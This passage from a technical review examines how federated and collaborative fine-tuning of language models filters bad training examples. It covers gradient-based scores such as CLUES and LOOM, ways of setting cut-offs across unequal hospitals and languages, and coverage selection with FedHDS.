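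*PPL-Factory* (2026) still selects examples by perplexity, but adapts the selection to the task and to the number of examples that can be used. Its subsets outperformed the full data on reasoning tasks. This is some evidence that the weak results of 2024 came at least partly from how the filter used perplexity.

In federated training, the newer methods still score examples by loss but apply it to different data or models. With *FLoKD* (2026), the server can rank public examples by their average loss under the shared model, which requires no computation from the participants but does not clean their private data. *Federated Reasoning Distillation Framework with Model Learnability-Aware Data Allocation* (2026) pairs a large model on the server with small ones at the participants and filters examples by loss on both sides. The filter adjusts as the models change and deliberately includes some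 examples whose value is still uncertain. FedDQC has no such step, so a hard example that stays below the cut-off at every scoring is never used, even if it would have been useful.

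## Scoring examples by their effect on trusted data

A score based on how well an answer fits its question can lead a participant to reject a correct answer to a hard question. If the participant also has some examples that everyone accepts as good, it can estimate whether training on a given example would make the model better or worse at these trusted ones, which is closer to what it wants to know.

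### The effect of one training step

Write g for the gradient of the model's loss on a private example. This is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. One step of plain gradient descent on the example moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on a trusted example with gradient g′ changes by about

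−η g′·g

The inner product g′·g multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. When it is positive, the step that lowers the loss on the private example also lowers the loss on the trusted one.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a trusted gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1. If a private example has gradient (1, 1), the inner product is 2 + 1 = 3, so a training step on that example should lower the trusted loss by 0.3. If another has gradient (−1, 0.5), the inner product is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so a step on it should raise the trusted loss by 0.15. A filter would keep the first example and drop the second.

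The estimate ignores curvature, so it gets worse as the steps get larger. It also combines direction and size in one number. If the trusted gradient is (2, 1), a gradient of (0.4, 0.2) points the same way and (2, −3) is almost at right angles to it, but both have an inner product of 1 with it and so the same predicted benefit. Dividing every gradient by its norm first would give scores of 1.00 and 0.12. *ClusterUCB* (2025), which covers choosing data held by one party, describes this normalisation as a way to reduce a bias linked to the length of the examples.

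### Influence functions and DataInf

An influence function estimates what would happen to the trusted loss if an example counted slightly more and the model then trained all the way to its new optimum. The formula is

−g′ᵀ H⁻¹ g

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ takes the rest of the training data into account. If the training loss curves steeply in some direction, the other examples already fix the parameters firmly there, and one more example changes little.

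H has a row and a column for every parameter. For an adapter with 8.4 million parameters, that means about 70 trillion entries. DataInf, one of the filters in the earlier comparisons, avoids building it. It approximates H by the average product of each training gradient with itself, adds a small constant λ so that an inverse exists, and then averages the inverses of the separate terms instead of inverting their average. Each of those inverses has a simple closed form. For a single layer and n training examples, the influence of example k comes out as

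(1/λ) [ (1/n) Σᵢ (g′·gᵢ)(gᵢ·gₖ) / (λ + gᵢ·gᵢ) − g′·gₖ ]

Negative scores are good because they mean a lower trusted loss. The last term is the earlier inner product with its sign reversed, and the sum corrects for the other examples. If the two private examples above are the whole training set and λ = 1, the helpful one scores −1.83 and the harmful one 0.83. Without the correction they would score −3 and 1.5, so the correction moves both scores closer to zero without changing their signs.

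### Adding up over a training run

A single inner product describes one moment in training. An example that teaches the basic format of an answer may help a lot at the start and do nothing later. TracIn, which *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats as the representative method of this kind, therefore computes the inner product at several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and adds up the results. Weighted by the learning rate ηₜ at each checkpoint t and summed over all trusted examples, the score is

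S = Σ ηₜ g′ₜ·gₜ

If the inner product is 3 at a checkpoint with learning rate 0.1 and −1 at a later one with learning rate 0.05, the score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.25. Higher scores are better. TracIn does not require H or a model at its optimum, but it does not account for how later training might undo an example's effect.

### How CLUES works

CLUES applies this sum to collaborative fine-tuning. Each participant fine-tunes a copy of the model on all its examples, including the bad ones, and saves checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computes the gradient of every private example and of every example in a public validation set. For each private example, it adds up the inner products of that example's gradients with the validation gradients and reports the total to the server as an estimate of how much the example helps on the validation set. The server scores ten anchor examples in the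 same way and sends back their average score as a cut-off. Participants discard the examples that score below it and retrain the original model on the rest, either in federated rounds or for a single merge.

Fine-tuning normally uses AdamW, which bases each step on a running average of recent gradients, the momentum m, and divides each parameter's step by √v, a measure of how large that parameter's gradients have recently been. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace each gradient in the score with m/(√v + ε), computed after updating m and v with that example, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

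The first-order argument supports this replacement for the private example, which causes the step. It does not support it for the trusted example, whose plain gradient measures the step's effect, but the printed formula replaces both. With the usual setting, the new momentum is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the new gradient. Leaving aside the division by √v, the product becomes

(0.9m + 0.1g′)·(0.9m + 0.1g) = 0.81 m·m + 0.09 m·g′ + 0.09 m·g + 0.01 g′·g

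Only the last two terms depend on the private example, and the coefficient on similarity to the momentum is nine times the coefficient on similarity to the trusted example. The momentum comes from training on the mixed data, including the bad examples. The experiments probably used plain gradients, because the paper's pseudocode uses them throughout and the published scores of bad examples are clearly negative, which would be unlikely if they all shared a large positive term. But anyone who implements the Adam formula should apply it to the private example only.

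Storing a gradient for every example takes a lot of memory, even with adapters. In Llama 2 7B, the gradient for rank-16 adapters on two matrices in each of the 32 layers contains about 8.4 million numbers. CLUES uses only the 262,144 from the first layer. At two bytes per number, the gradients for 800 examples take up about 0.4 gigabytes per checkpoint instead of 13.

Zhao and colleagues chose the first layer because of what they call a cancellation effect. They argue that different examples share much of the same computation in the last layer, so their influences are large and contradict one another. As a result, they say, deleting an example that looks influential often changes little. Using first-layer gradients, they correctly classified 90.69% of examples as good or bad, compared with 83.01% using last-layer gradients. They give no figures for the thirty layers in between.

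Newer work suggests that the scaling of the gradients may be part of the problem. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the top eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B accounted for two thirds of the gradients' total squared size. After Adam's scaling, the total was spread evenly over the layers. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) points to another risk, which is that small changes in wording or formatting can alter a gradient score even when the content stays the same. Its method picks layers whose gradients are stable under such changes. The first layer works directly on the representations of individual tokens, so it is probably fairly sensitive to wording, but the CLUES experiments did not test this.

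Zhao and colleagues also present collaborative learning as an optimisation problem with two levels. In the inner problem, each participant k trains on the examples that pass the cut-off τ and arrives at parameters θₖ(τ). In the outer problem, the server looks for the τ that minimises

loss(θ₁(τ), …, θ_K(τ); anchor data)

Solving this properly would mean trying many cut-offs and retraining every participant's model each time. CLUES calculates the cut-off τ only once, from the anchor scores, so the formulation defines the cut-off's purpose but doesn't guarantee that the calculated value works well.

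Zhao and colleagues also leave unclear which model a participant should use for scoring. They describe the method as using the participant's own fine-tuned model, but later write that in federated training they computed the scores with the shared one. The choice could matter for a hospital with mostly bad data. Its own model will gradually memorise the swapped answers, and the gradient of a memorised answer is close to zero, so the scores of these bad examples drift toward zero instead of staying negative. Scoring with early checkpoints, from before the model has memorised much, should reduce this drift.

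### Results on medical questions

The medical experiment uses the twenty-participant setting and the GPT-4 grades described earlier. The exam column shows the average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. There are no merging results for this task.

| Training data | Mistral 7B, GPT-4 grade | Mistral 7B, exams | Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 grade | Llama 2 7B, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
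| All examples, undamaged | 0.165 | 0.343 | 0.265 | 0.424 |
| Mixed, no filter | 0.085 | 0.194 | 0.095 | 0.311 |
| Clean-data baseline | 0.160 | 0.233 | 0.099 | 0.440 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.079 | 0.346 | 0.045 | 0.362 |
| IFD filter | 0.087 | 0.287 | 0.050 | 0.346 |
| DataInf filter | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.335 |
| CLUES | 0.161 | 0.309 | 0.210 | 0.356 |

The Mistral grades are the best evidence for CLUES. Filtering with CLUES nearly doubled the grade and brought it level with the clean-data baseline, while the other three filters hardly changed it. The gain is about 15 marks over 200 answers, which is probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions.

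On the exams, however, perplexity filtering beat CLUES with both models, by 0.346 to 0.309 with Mistral and narrowly with Llama. This result is hard to interpret. Three of the Mistral models, including the clean-data baseline, did worse than random guessing, probably because they often failed to answer in a usable form. The exam scores therefore partly measure whether a model could still pick an option after fine-tuning, and perplexity filtering may have preserved that ability better than CLUES did without preserving any more medical knowledge.

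The Llama grades are stranger. CLUES scored 0.210, more than twice the 0.099 of the clean-data baseline, which Zhao and colleagues call the "theoretical upper bound". A filter could beat that baseline by dropping any undamaged examples that are useless and keeping any damaged ones that are still worth training on, such as a long answer that lost its last sentence. But those choices would have to matter enormously to double the score, and if CLUES separates good from bad about as well here as it does elsewhere, it trained on nearly the same examples as the baseline.

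The difference is about 22 marks over 200 answers, or about three standard errors if each answer gets either 0 or 1, so the choice of test questions doesn't easily explain it. Variation between training runs might explain it, as the paper reports one number per setting, with no repeated runs. But the other model scores higher on the exams, 0.440 to 0.356.

The grading may also be at fault. The exam accuracies of the clean-data baseline and the perplexity filter, 0.440 and 0.362, are identical to those in the even split of the 2024 twenty-participant study, which used the same model and the same numbers of participants, examples and rounds. But GPT-4 gave the two models 0.455 and 0.392 in that study, and 0.099 and 0.045 here. If these are the same trained models, a change in the grading procedure alone cut their grades by more than three quarters. In that case, the comparison with CLUES is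 valid only if all the models were graded the same way. I would not read the Llama result as evidence that filtered data can be twice as good as clean data.

### Results on multilingual and financial data

In the multilingual experiment, each of the six participants had 1,052 questions. Some of these were damaged, but the share was not reported. GPT-4 graded the answers in the same way.

| Training data | Mistral 7B, federated | Mistral 7B, merged | Llama 2 7B, federated | Llama 2 7B, merged |
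|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, undamaged | 0.455 | 0.540 | 0.450 | 0.505 |
| Mixed, no filter | 0.420 | 0.515 | 0.440 | 0.485 |
| Clean-data baseline | 0.451 | 0.530 | 0.449 | 0.490 |
| CLUES | 0.435 | 0.525 | 0.477 | 0.487 |

CLUES improved on no filter in all four columns, but by only 0.015, 0.010, 0.037 and 0.002. On 200 answers, these gains range from less than half a mark to about seven marks. A score near 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.035 at that sample size, so none of the gains can be distinguished from noise on its own. There was also little room for improvement, since even the clean-data baseline beat the unfiltered model by no more than 0.031. With merged Llama models, the choice between linear merging and TIES changed the score by 0.017, far more than the filter did.

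Some of the sample answers do improve with filtering. One question in Chinese is about what a doctor should do when labour is progressing normally. The model trained on unfiltered data chose an immediate caesarean. The model trained on filtered data correctly chose close observation, but its explanation was still poor.

In the main financial experiment, Zhao and colleagues damaged the same share of data at each of the four participants, who together held 8,000 questions. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 twice, once with the answer placed before a benchmark output and once with it placed after.

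| Share of bad data | No filter | CLUES |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.740 | – |
| 20% | 3.474 | 3.627 |
| 50% | 2.963 | 3.718 |
| 80% | 2.916 | 3.834 |
| 100% | 2.286 | – |

The gain at 80% damage is 0.918, the largest on this task. But the filtered score rises as the data get worse, until it exceeds the score for undamaged data. About 6,400 good examples remain at 20% damage and only about 1,600 at 80%, so the model seems to do better with a quarter as many. One possible reason is that local training makes a fixed number of passes through the data, so a smaller collection changes the original model less, which may suit this task. Differences of 0.2 may also just be noise. Training on 1,600 undamaged examples would help distinguish these explanations and show how much of the gain comes from removing bad answers.

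With the uneven shares of bad data described earlier, the filtered model scored 3.855 with TIES and 3.776 with linear merging. The paper gives no unfiltered score for that split.

Only the medical grades support the claim that CLUES beats likelihood scores, because the other two experiments don't include a competing filter. None of the three experiments includes FedDQC.

### What it costs

A likelihood score such as IFD requires only two forward passes per example. CLUES requires a forward and a backward pass per example at every checkpoint, after a complete training run done only to produce the checkpoints. Suppose a hospital has 800 examples, trains on them three times and saves three checkpoints. It runs 2,400 forward and backward passes to train and 2,400 more to score, all before the real training begins. IFD would take 1,600 forward passes. Using only the first layer's gradients saves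 memory but hardly any time, because backpropagation must pass through all the later layers to reach the first.

Zhao and colleagues publish no timings, but in their formulas the computation grows with the number of private examples multiplied by the number of trusted ones. A participant can avoid this growth because the sum of g′·g over all trusted examples equals the inner product of g with the sum of the trusted gradients. The participant can add up the trusted gradients once per checkpoint and then compute a single inner product for each private example.

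The closest available measurement is for DataInf in the FedDQC experiments, where scoring took longer than training. Gradient scores can be computed faster. Chen and colleagues compute theirs during the backward pass of ordinary training, so selection adds 0.5 seconds, or 5.4%, to a step of 9.2 seconds. Most of that added time is spent writing and reading each example's gradient.

### When the trusted set is too narrow

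The usefulness of these scores depends on what the trusted data covers. In the earlier model with two parameters, suppose the trusted gradient, (2, 1), comes from questions about common diseases, while good questions about a rare disease have the gradient (−1, 2). The inner product of the two gradients is zero, so a good example about the rare disease scores zero and fails any positive cut-off, however useful it may be.

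The filter dropped the private example with gradient (−1, 0.5) because it raises the trusted loss by 0.15, but the same example would lower the loss on the rare disease by 0.2. It may be a good example from a hospital whose patients are missing from the trusted set.

*Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that selecting the examples most similar to a narrow target set can favour ones that conflict with the model's general abilities, such as medical misconceptions that contradict ordinary reasoning. The scores miss this conflict because the target set contains no examples that would reveal it.

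The way a method combines effects across the trusted examples changes which training examples score well. CLUES adds up the effects on all of them, so a specialised example gains little from the many trusted questions it doesn't affect. LESS, a selection method for data with a single owner, treats the target as several subtasks. As *ClusterUCB* describes it, LESS averages the influence within each subtask and then takes the largest of those averages. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rare-disease example above would have an average effect of 0 on common diseases and 0.5 on its own subject, so it would score 0.5. This helps keep specialised data in the training set, provided that there are trusted examples for every speciality. However, an example that helps one subject can pass even if it harms every other subject.

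Zhao and colleagues tested CLUES only under favourable conditions. They took the trusted examples from the same collections as the training data, and their pseudocode gives every participant a matching validation set. A group of real hospitals would need good public examples for each language and speciality, and such examples are likely to be scarcest for the hospitals with the most unusual data.

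Scoring may also favour examples that share the trusted examples' style. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* lists earlier findings that gradient similarity follows a text's format more closely than its content. In one case, selecting data whose gradients matched those of harmful examples produced lists, bullet points and maths questions. In another, the size of LESS's influence scores tracked answer length.

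The published CLUES scores are open to the same interpretation. One Chinese answer stops after the word "ischaemic", with which two of the four options begin, and its score is −0.43. A likelihood score would hardly react to the missing text. But good answers in this collection usually name an option and then explain it, so the low score may reflect the absence of an explanation and not the missing diagnosis. That is fine for finding truncated answers. It would be less welcome at a hospital whose doctors write correct answers in three words. (The published scores also need some caution. A good and a bad Spanish example have −0.67 and 0.67, which agree to sixteen decimal places apart from the sign, so at least one is probably a copying error.)

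### Doing without trusted data

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents LOOM, a method that uses the training data themselves as the reference. At each training step, LOOM draws 128 candidate examples and scores each one by the average inner product of its gradient with those of the other 127. An example scores well if training on it would also improve the model on the other candidates. LOOM then selects up to 64 examples, avoiding redundant ones, and gives each a weight.

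Earlier methods of this type compared each example with the average of the whole batch, including the example itself. This can inflate the scores of wrong answers, because an example's inner product with itself is the squared length of its gradient, and wrong answers tend to have long gradients. Suppose a batch of four has the gradients (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−4, 2), and the last belongs to a wrong answer. The wrong answer scores 3 against the average of all four, tied with the best of the good examples. When each example is scored against the average of the other three instead, the wrong answer scores −2.67 and is the only one below zero.

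Chen and colleagues replaced some responses in the training data with responses to other prompts, the same defect as swapped answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and code, with four runs of each. The table shows average accuracy at different shares of wrong responses. It also shows what share of the selected examples had wrong responses when 20% of the data were wrong.

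| Method | Trusted examples | 0% wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | Wrong among selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | None | 54.2 | 51.1 | 47.4 | 20.0% |
| GradMatch | None | 53.7 | 50.2 | 46.3 | 27.5% |
| GREATS | Five per task | 54.6 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 9.8% |
| LOOM | None | 56.5 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 3.6% |

GradMatch includes each example in its own reference and selects wrong responses more often than chance. Like CLUES, GREATS compares candidates with trusted examples, but it does so during training. LOOM beat GREATS without any trusted data, probably because an average over 127 gradients is much steadier than an average over five. This result is evidence against using very small trusted sets in general, but it is only weak evidence about large ones.

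Trusted data still helped when the training data did not represent the task. GREATS scored 60.4 and LOOM scored 58.9 on a multilingual question-answering test where the training data was mostly in English. Combining the two references gave 61.0.

LOOM also discards some good examples. Chen and colleagues inspected the 500 examples it weighted lowest in one run. Of these, 31% had answers inconsistent with the question or the options, and 19% were truncated or malformed. Another 19% were correct and well formed but disagreed with the rest of their batch.

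All of these experiments used data with one owner. In the paper, distributed training means several processors exchanging gradients within one system. A hospital could run LOOM on its own batches without sending the server anything extra, and its own data would then be the standard for comparison. Randomly swapped answers might still stand out in a fairly bad collection, because their gradients have little in common. A faulty export that adds the same wrong sentence to thousands of answers would be harder to catch, because those gradients agree closely and LOOM would treat the fault as something worth learning. The tests also stopped at 40% wrong responses, far less than in the harsh split of the 2024 study.

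Comparing examples across hospitals would make such a fault easier to spot, but the hospitals would have to exchange gradients of individual examples, and small contributors could lose out. When Chen and colleagues pooled their four training sets, mathematics problems made up 5.3% of the data, and LOOM scored 54.3 on mathematics, below the 55.1 from training on all the data. Calculating the averages separately within each source raised the mathematics score to 57.9. If hospitals did the same, each would again be judging its examples by its own data.

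## Setting one quality cut-off across unequal participants

A score only ranks examples, so someone still has to choose a cut-off. If each hospital chose its own, the one with the worst records would probably be the most lenient. The server can instead send every participant the same rule. Work on collaborative fine-tuning includes four such rules. In the table, "bad share" means the proportion of bad examples in all participants' combined data.

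| Rule | What someone must know first | What participants send | What the server sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed share at each participant | The bad share | Nothing | A percentage |
| Pool all scores and cut at the bad share | The bad share | Every example's score | A cut-off score |
| Use a score fixed in advance | A score that separates good from bad for this model and data | Nothing | A cut-off score |
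| Use the average score of about ten anchor examples | About ten examples known to be good | Nothing | A cut-off score |

The first two rules depend on the share of bad data, which nobody knows in practice because nobody can read all the data. Pooling also reveals every score to the server, which reduces privacy.

### Four participants, worked through

The financial experiment in CLUES with unequal participants shows what goes wrong with a fixed share. Overall, 60% of the examples are good, so the rule tells each of the four participants to keep the best 1,200 of its 2,000. Suppose that the scores rank every good example above every bad one:

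| Participant | Good | Bad | Good kept | Bad kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,600 | 400 | 800 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total | 4,800 | 3,200 | 3,800 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of kept examples that are good, is 3,800/4,800, or 79.17%. Recall, the share of good examples that the rule keeps, is also 3,800/4,800. The rule correctly keeps 3,800 good examples and rejects 2,200 bad ones, so its accuracy is 6,000/8,000, or 75%.

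These are exactly the figures that Zhao and colleagues report for selection by ratio. A perfect ranking would produce the same errors, so the fixed share alone can explain them. The real ranking may still have been imperfect, because the cut at every participant falls at least 200 places from the boundary between good and bad data, and a few mix-ups near that boundary would not change the counts.

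Changing the percentage doesn't help much. Keeping 20% of each participant's data removes all the bad examples but also two thirds of the good ones. Raising the share to 90% keeps every good example but also 2,400 bad ones. A fixed share works well only if the participants have similar shares of bad data.

With the same perfect ranking, pooling the scores and removing the worst 40% would keep all 4,800 good examples and no bad ones. But the operator would have to know that 40% of the data were bad. An estimate of 20% would let in 1,600 bad examples, and an estimate of 60% would throw away 1,600 good ones.

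A participant could also read 100 of its own examples, chosen at random, estimate what share of its data is bad to within about ten percentage points, and set its cut-off to match. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tested this, but it would suit an honest hospital that can spare a few hours of a doctor's time.

### How the single cut-offs compare

Zhao and colleagues did not include the pooled rule in this experiment, but they tested the other two:

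| Rule | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share at each participant | 79.17% | 79.17% | 75.00% |
| Score fixed in advance | 92.77% | 99.13% | 95.00% |
| Average anchor score | 97.44% | 99.38% | 97.91% |

With 4,800 good examples, the score fixed in advance lets through about 370 bad ones and loses about 40 good ones. The anchor average lets through about 125 and loses about 30. Both do much better than the fixed share, which is good evidence for using the same cut-off score for all participants when they differ in quality but work on the same subject.

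The evidence that anchors beat a score fixed in advance is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they chose the fixed score, and a different value might have done better. The two cut-offs also cannot have been applied to the same set of scores, because the anchor average kept more good examples than the fixed score and about 250 fewer bad ones. On one set of scores, a cut-off that keeps more good examples must be lower, so it keeps at least as many bad ones.

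Combined with precision and recall, the accuracies also imply that 58% of the data were good in one test and 65% in the other, when both should be 60%. The two rules may have been tested on different training runs, or on data with different random damage, so the difference of almost three points may have little to do with the anchors.

In their 2024 study with twenty participants, Zhao and colleagues compared the anchor average with pooling in the uneven split, scoring examples by the probability ratio. They found that the anchor average left a lower proportion of bad data than either the fixed share or the pooled cut. They present this as a success for the anchors, and it is impressive that the rule achieved this without being given the proportion of bad data.

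But the pooled cut and the anchor average are both single cut-offs on the same ranking. If the anchor average left proportionally less bad data, it was almost certainly the stricter of the two, and in that case it also discarded more good examples. The study's discussion covers only the proportion of bad data, so it does not establish which rule better balanced removing bad examples against keeping good ones.

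### Why the anchor average should be too strict

If the anchors are typical good examples and scores are distributed symmetrically, about half of all good examples will score below the anchor average. Using that average as the cut-off should therefore discard about half the good data, however well the score works. Yet CLUES reports that the rule kept 99.38% of the good data in the four-participant experiment, and over 99% when every participant had the same share of bad data and that share was raised from 20% to 80%.

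Chance cannot account for this. Suppose the good scores and the bad scores each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. To keep 99.38% of the good examples, the cut-off must be 2.5 standard deviations below their average. The average of ten randomly chosen good examples has a standard error of only 0.32 standard deviations, so it would have to fall about eight standard errors below the true average to land at that cut-off.

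The anchors probably had lower scores than good private examples, then, or the cut-off was not really their average. A few features of the method could produce this:

- The printed formula for private examples adds up the effects on all validation examples, while the formula for anchors in the pseudocode leaves out that sum. With 100 validation examples, a private example that lowers each loss by 0.005 scores 0.5, and an equally good anchor scores 0.005.
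- The appendix describes the server as setting the cut-off from the anchors' scores *and* the participants' scores, without giving a formula. The main text mentions only the anchors.
- Each participant may score its data with its own fine-tuned model, and the server must use some model to score the anchors. Gradients from different models can differ in size, so the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale.

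The missing sum is an attractive explanation because it would put the cut-off close to zero, the point that separates helpful examples from harmful ones. If this explanation is right, the good results support a cut-off near zero but provide little evidence about averaging anchors. But the missing sum may be an error in the pseudocode that is absent from the code. Zhao and colleagues found that the cut-off moved as the share of bad data changed. This is consistent with all three explanations, because the models that produce the scores change too.

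A few good examples with extremely negative scores could also pull the average for good examples so low that 99% of them score above it. But most sets of ten anchors would include none of those few, so the cut-off would usually fall among the ordinary good examples and remove many of them.

Anyone rebuilding the method should check what share of held-out good examples pass the cut-off before trusting it. If about half pass, the code is computing the average as described.

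### Ten anchors are too few

Even if losing half the good data were acceptable, the loss would be hard to predict. For bell-shaped scores, the average of ten anchors falls within 0.62 standard deviations of the true average 95% of the time. Within that range, the rule keeps between 27% and 73% of the good data, depending only on which ten examples the operator happened to choose. A hundred anchors would narrow this to between 42% and 58%, but the rule would still discard about half.

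A lower quantile of the anchors' scores would be a more natural choice. Zhao and colleagues did not test one, but we can calculate its effect if the anchors are a random sample of good data. Cutting at the lowest of ten anchor scores would discard 9% of good examples on average, whatever the shape of the distribution, but with any one set of anchors the share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 31%. With 100 anchors, cutting at the fifth-lowest score would discard about 5% on average and usually between 2% and 10%.

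Keeping more good data means keeping more bad data unless the score separates the two well. Suppose 60% of the examples are good and that bad examples score two standard deviations lower on average, with the same spread:

| Cut-off | Good kept | Bad kept | Good share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average good score | 50% | 2% | 97% |
| Score that 5% of good examples fall below | 95% | 36% | 80% |

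The better row depends on how much good data the participants have and how much harm the bad examples do. A rule based only on good anchors cannot identify the better row, because the anchors provide no information about how bad examples score.

### Matching the whole distribution

An older method uses more of the information in the scores. In *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning*, Tuor, Wang and colleagues (2020) score training examples for image classifiers by their loss under a small model trained on trusted data, so a high score is bad. They hold back some of the trusted examples from that training and compute the losses of those examples. Every participant sends the server the losses of its own examples, and the server pools them. For each possible cut-off λ, the server compares the losses of the held-back examples with the pooled losses at or below λ. It chooses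 the λ that makes the two distributions most alike.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance measures how closely the remaining pooled losses resemble the trusted losses. It is the largest gap, over all values x, between the share of trusted losses up to x and the share of remaining pooled losses up to x.

Suppose the trusted losses and the good private losses are both spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the bad private losses lie between 3 and 6. A cut-off at 1, the trusted average, keeps only losses up to 1, but half of the trusted losses are higher, so the distance is 0.5. With no cut-off and 60% good data, 60% of the pooled losses are at most 2, compared with all of the trusted losses, so the distance is 0.4. Any cut-off between 2 and 3 removes exactly the bad examples and makes the distance zero. The server does not need to know what share of the data is bad, and the method has no built-in tendency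 to discard half the good data.

Tuor and colleagues tested this with at least 100 simulated participants. In one test, about 37.5% of the handwritten characters had wrong labels. In others, half or three quarters of the images came from unrelated collections. The filtered models performed almost as well as models trained only on the relevant, correctly labelled images. Changing the amount of trusted data from 1% to 5% of the original collection made almost no difference. In the handwriting tests, the trusted images came from only a few of the writers, so the method also worked for participants whose handwriting was not in the trusted set.

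This design is promising for language models but needs new tests. Even 1% of the handwriting collection is about 700 images, far more than ten anchors. An image classifier's loss also depends on one label, while a language model's loss on an answer varies with length, phrasing and subject. The losses of good and bad answers may therefore overlap much more than they do in image classification.

### How much a wrong cut-off costs

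FedDQC's cut-off λ is a score that someone chooses in advance. In their main comparisons, Du and colleagues set λ so that each filter kept the same amount of data, which gives an operator no guidance on what value to use.

Du and colleagues also varied λ on the half-swapped PubMedQA data. Accuracy stayed fairly stable and always beat plain federated averaging. It fell more sharply when the filter kept fewer than about 4,000 examples, the number of good ones, than when it kept more. On this evidence, an operator who is unsure should choose the more lenient cut-off. (The paper also states that the good share rises as the threshold falls. Since the method keeps examples scoring *above* the threshold, the reverse should be true, and this is probably a slip.)

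The result may be partly due to FedDQC's training order. A lenient cut-off adds examples with low scores, but FedDQC trains on those last, when the learning rate is very small, so the additional bad examples have little chance to do harm. In random order, they would get the same weight as the others, and a lenient cut-off might do more harm. The test also spread the bad data evenly across participants, so it does not measure how well one λ works when some participants have worse data than others.

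FedDQC scores data repeatedly, and the scores change as the model learns the subject, so the same λ can become stricter or more lenient.

### When good examples score differently

The same score can indicate different quality when participants work in different languages or subjects. In the sample scores that Zhao and colleagues publish from their multilingual experiment, a good English answer has 0.47 and a good Chinese answer has 0.24, while the bad answer in each language has a negative score. A cut-off at the average of the two good scores, about 0.36, would reject the good Chinese answer, whereas a cut-off at zero would classify all four answers correctly. Two good answers can't establish that Chinese scores are generally lower, but they show how an average could penalise one language.

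Ten anchors shared among six languages would average fewer than two per language. The pseudocode in CLUES lists a separate anchor set for each participant, but the method combines them to set one cut-off. Zhao and colleagues do not report selection accuracy by language, so it is unclear whether the filter removed more good data from some languages than from others.

The same problem arises with pooled web text. *propella-1* (2026), a paper on labelling documents by properties such as educational value, compared identically processed text in six European languages. Information density and commercial bias differed most between the languages, while educational value was more uniform. The paper concludes that a single threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

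*FineWeb2* (2025) tested several ways of adapting English cut-offs to other languages. Suppose an English filter removes documents whose average word length is below 4, and English has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The cut-off is then two standard deviations below the mean. If German has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.75, two standard deviations below the mean is 4.5. Multiplying the English cut-off by the ratio of the means gives 4.8 instead. Other methods set the cut-off to remove the same fraction as in English, or exactly the lowest 10% of a reference collection such as Wikipedia.

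The experiments used 207 models across nine languages, and the best rule depended on the group of filters. Removing the lowest 10% of the reference data worked best for one group, matching the English fraction for another, and the standard-deviation rule for a third. The success of the 10% rule is the closest thing to a test of the lower-quantile idea, although it involved simple text statistics and pretraining data, not answers to medical questions.

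Keeping a fixed share can also make sense within each language. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) compared keeping the top 10%, 15% and 20% of documents in Chinese, German and French. The top 10% was competitive overall, but filters trained on a different set of reference examples did better when they kept more. A fixed share is useful because it isn't affected by differences in typical scores between languages, but it also doesn't adjust for differences in quality, which is why it failed in the four-participant example.

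If each hospital works in its own language, the server cannot easily tell whether a low average score comes from bad data or from the language. Suppose good English answers score 0.5, bad ones score 0, and good Chinese answers score 0.2. An English hospital with 60% bad data and a Chinese hospital with none would both average 0.2, even though the English hospital should discard most of its data and the Chinese hospital should keep all of it.

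Trusted examples in each language would resolve this. For each language or speciality, the server could compute a lower quantile from a separate anchor set and send it out as the cut-off. Since the anchors are public, participants could also score them with the same model they use on their own data, which would remove the mismatch in scales. Zhao and colleagues did not test these proposals, which need many more trusted examples than current designs use. At 100 anchors per language, the six-language experiment would need 600 anchors, equal to almost a tenth of its 6,312 training examples.

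The anchors would also need checking, especially in less common languages. *FineWeb2* reports that some language editions of Wikipedia, which the project used as its reference, contained so much English that many of the words identified as typical of the language were English. A cut-off computed from such a collection could favour English text while appearing to be tailored to the intended language.

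## Choosing representative examples and weighting participants

A quality cut-off judges every example separately. If forty hospitals each hold a thousand sound answers about high blood pressure, all forty thousand pass, and the model trains repeatedly on much the same material. Selection for coverage instead looks for a small set that includes every kind of example. It does not check whether answers are correct, so it can complement a quality filter but not replace one.

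### How FedHDS chooses examples

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, present a coverage method called FedHDS. It chooses examples afresh in every round:

1. Each participant in the round runs the shared model on all its examples. For each one, it records the hidden state of the last token (the list of numbers that a layer computes for that token) at every layer.
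2. It compresses these lists to two numbers with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. Every example becomes a point on a flat map.
3. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups the points wherever they are dense, without needing to know the number of groups in advance. The participant sends the centre of each group to the server.
4. The server clusters the centres from all participants in the same way and picks the most central one in each cluster.
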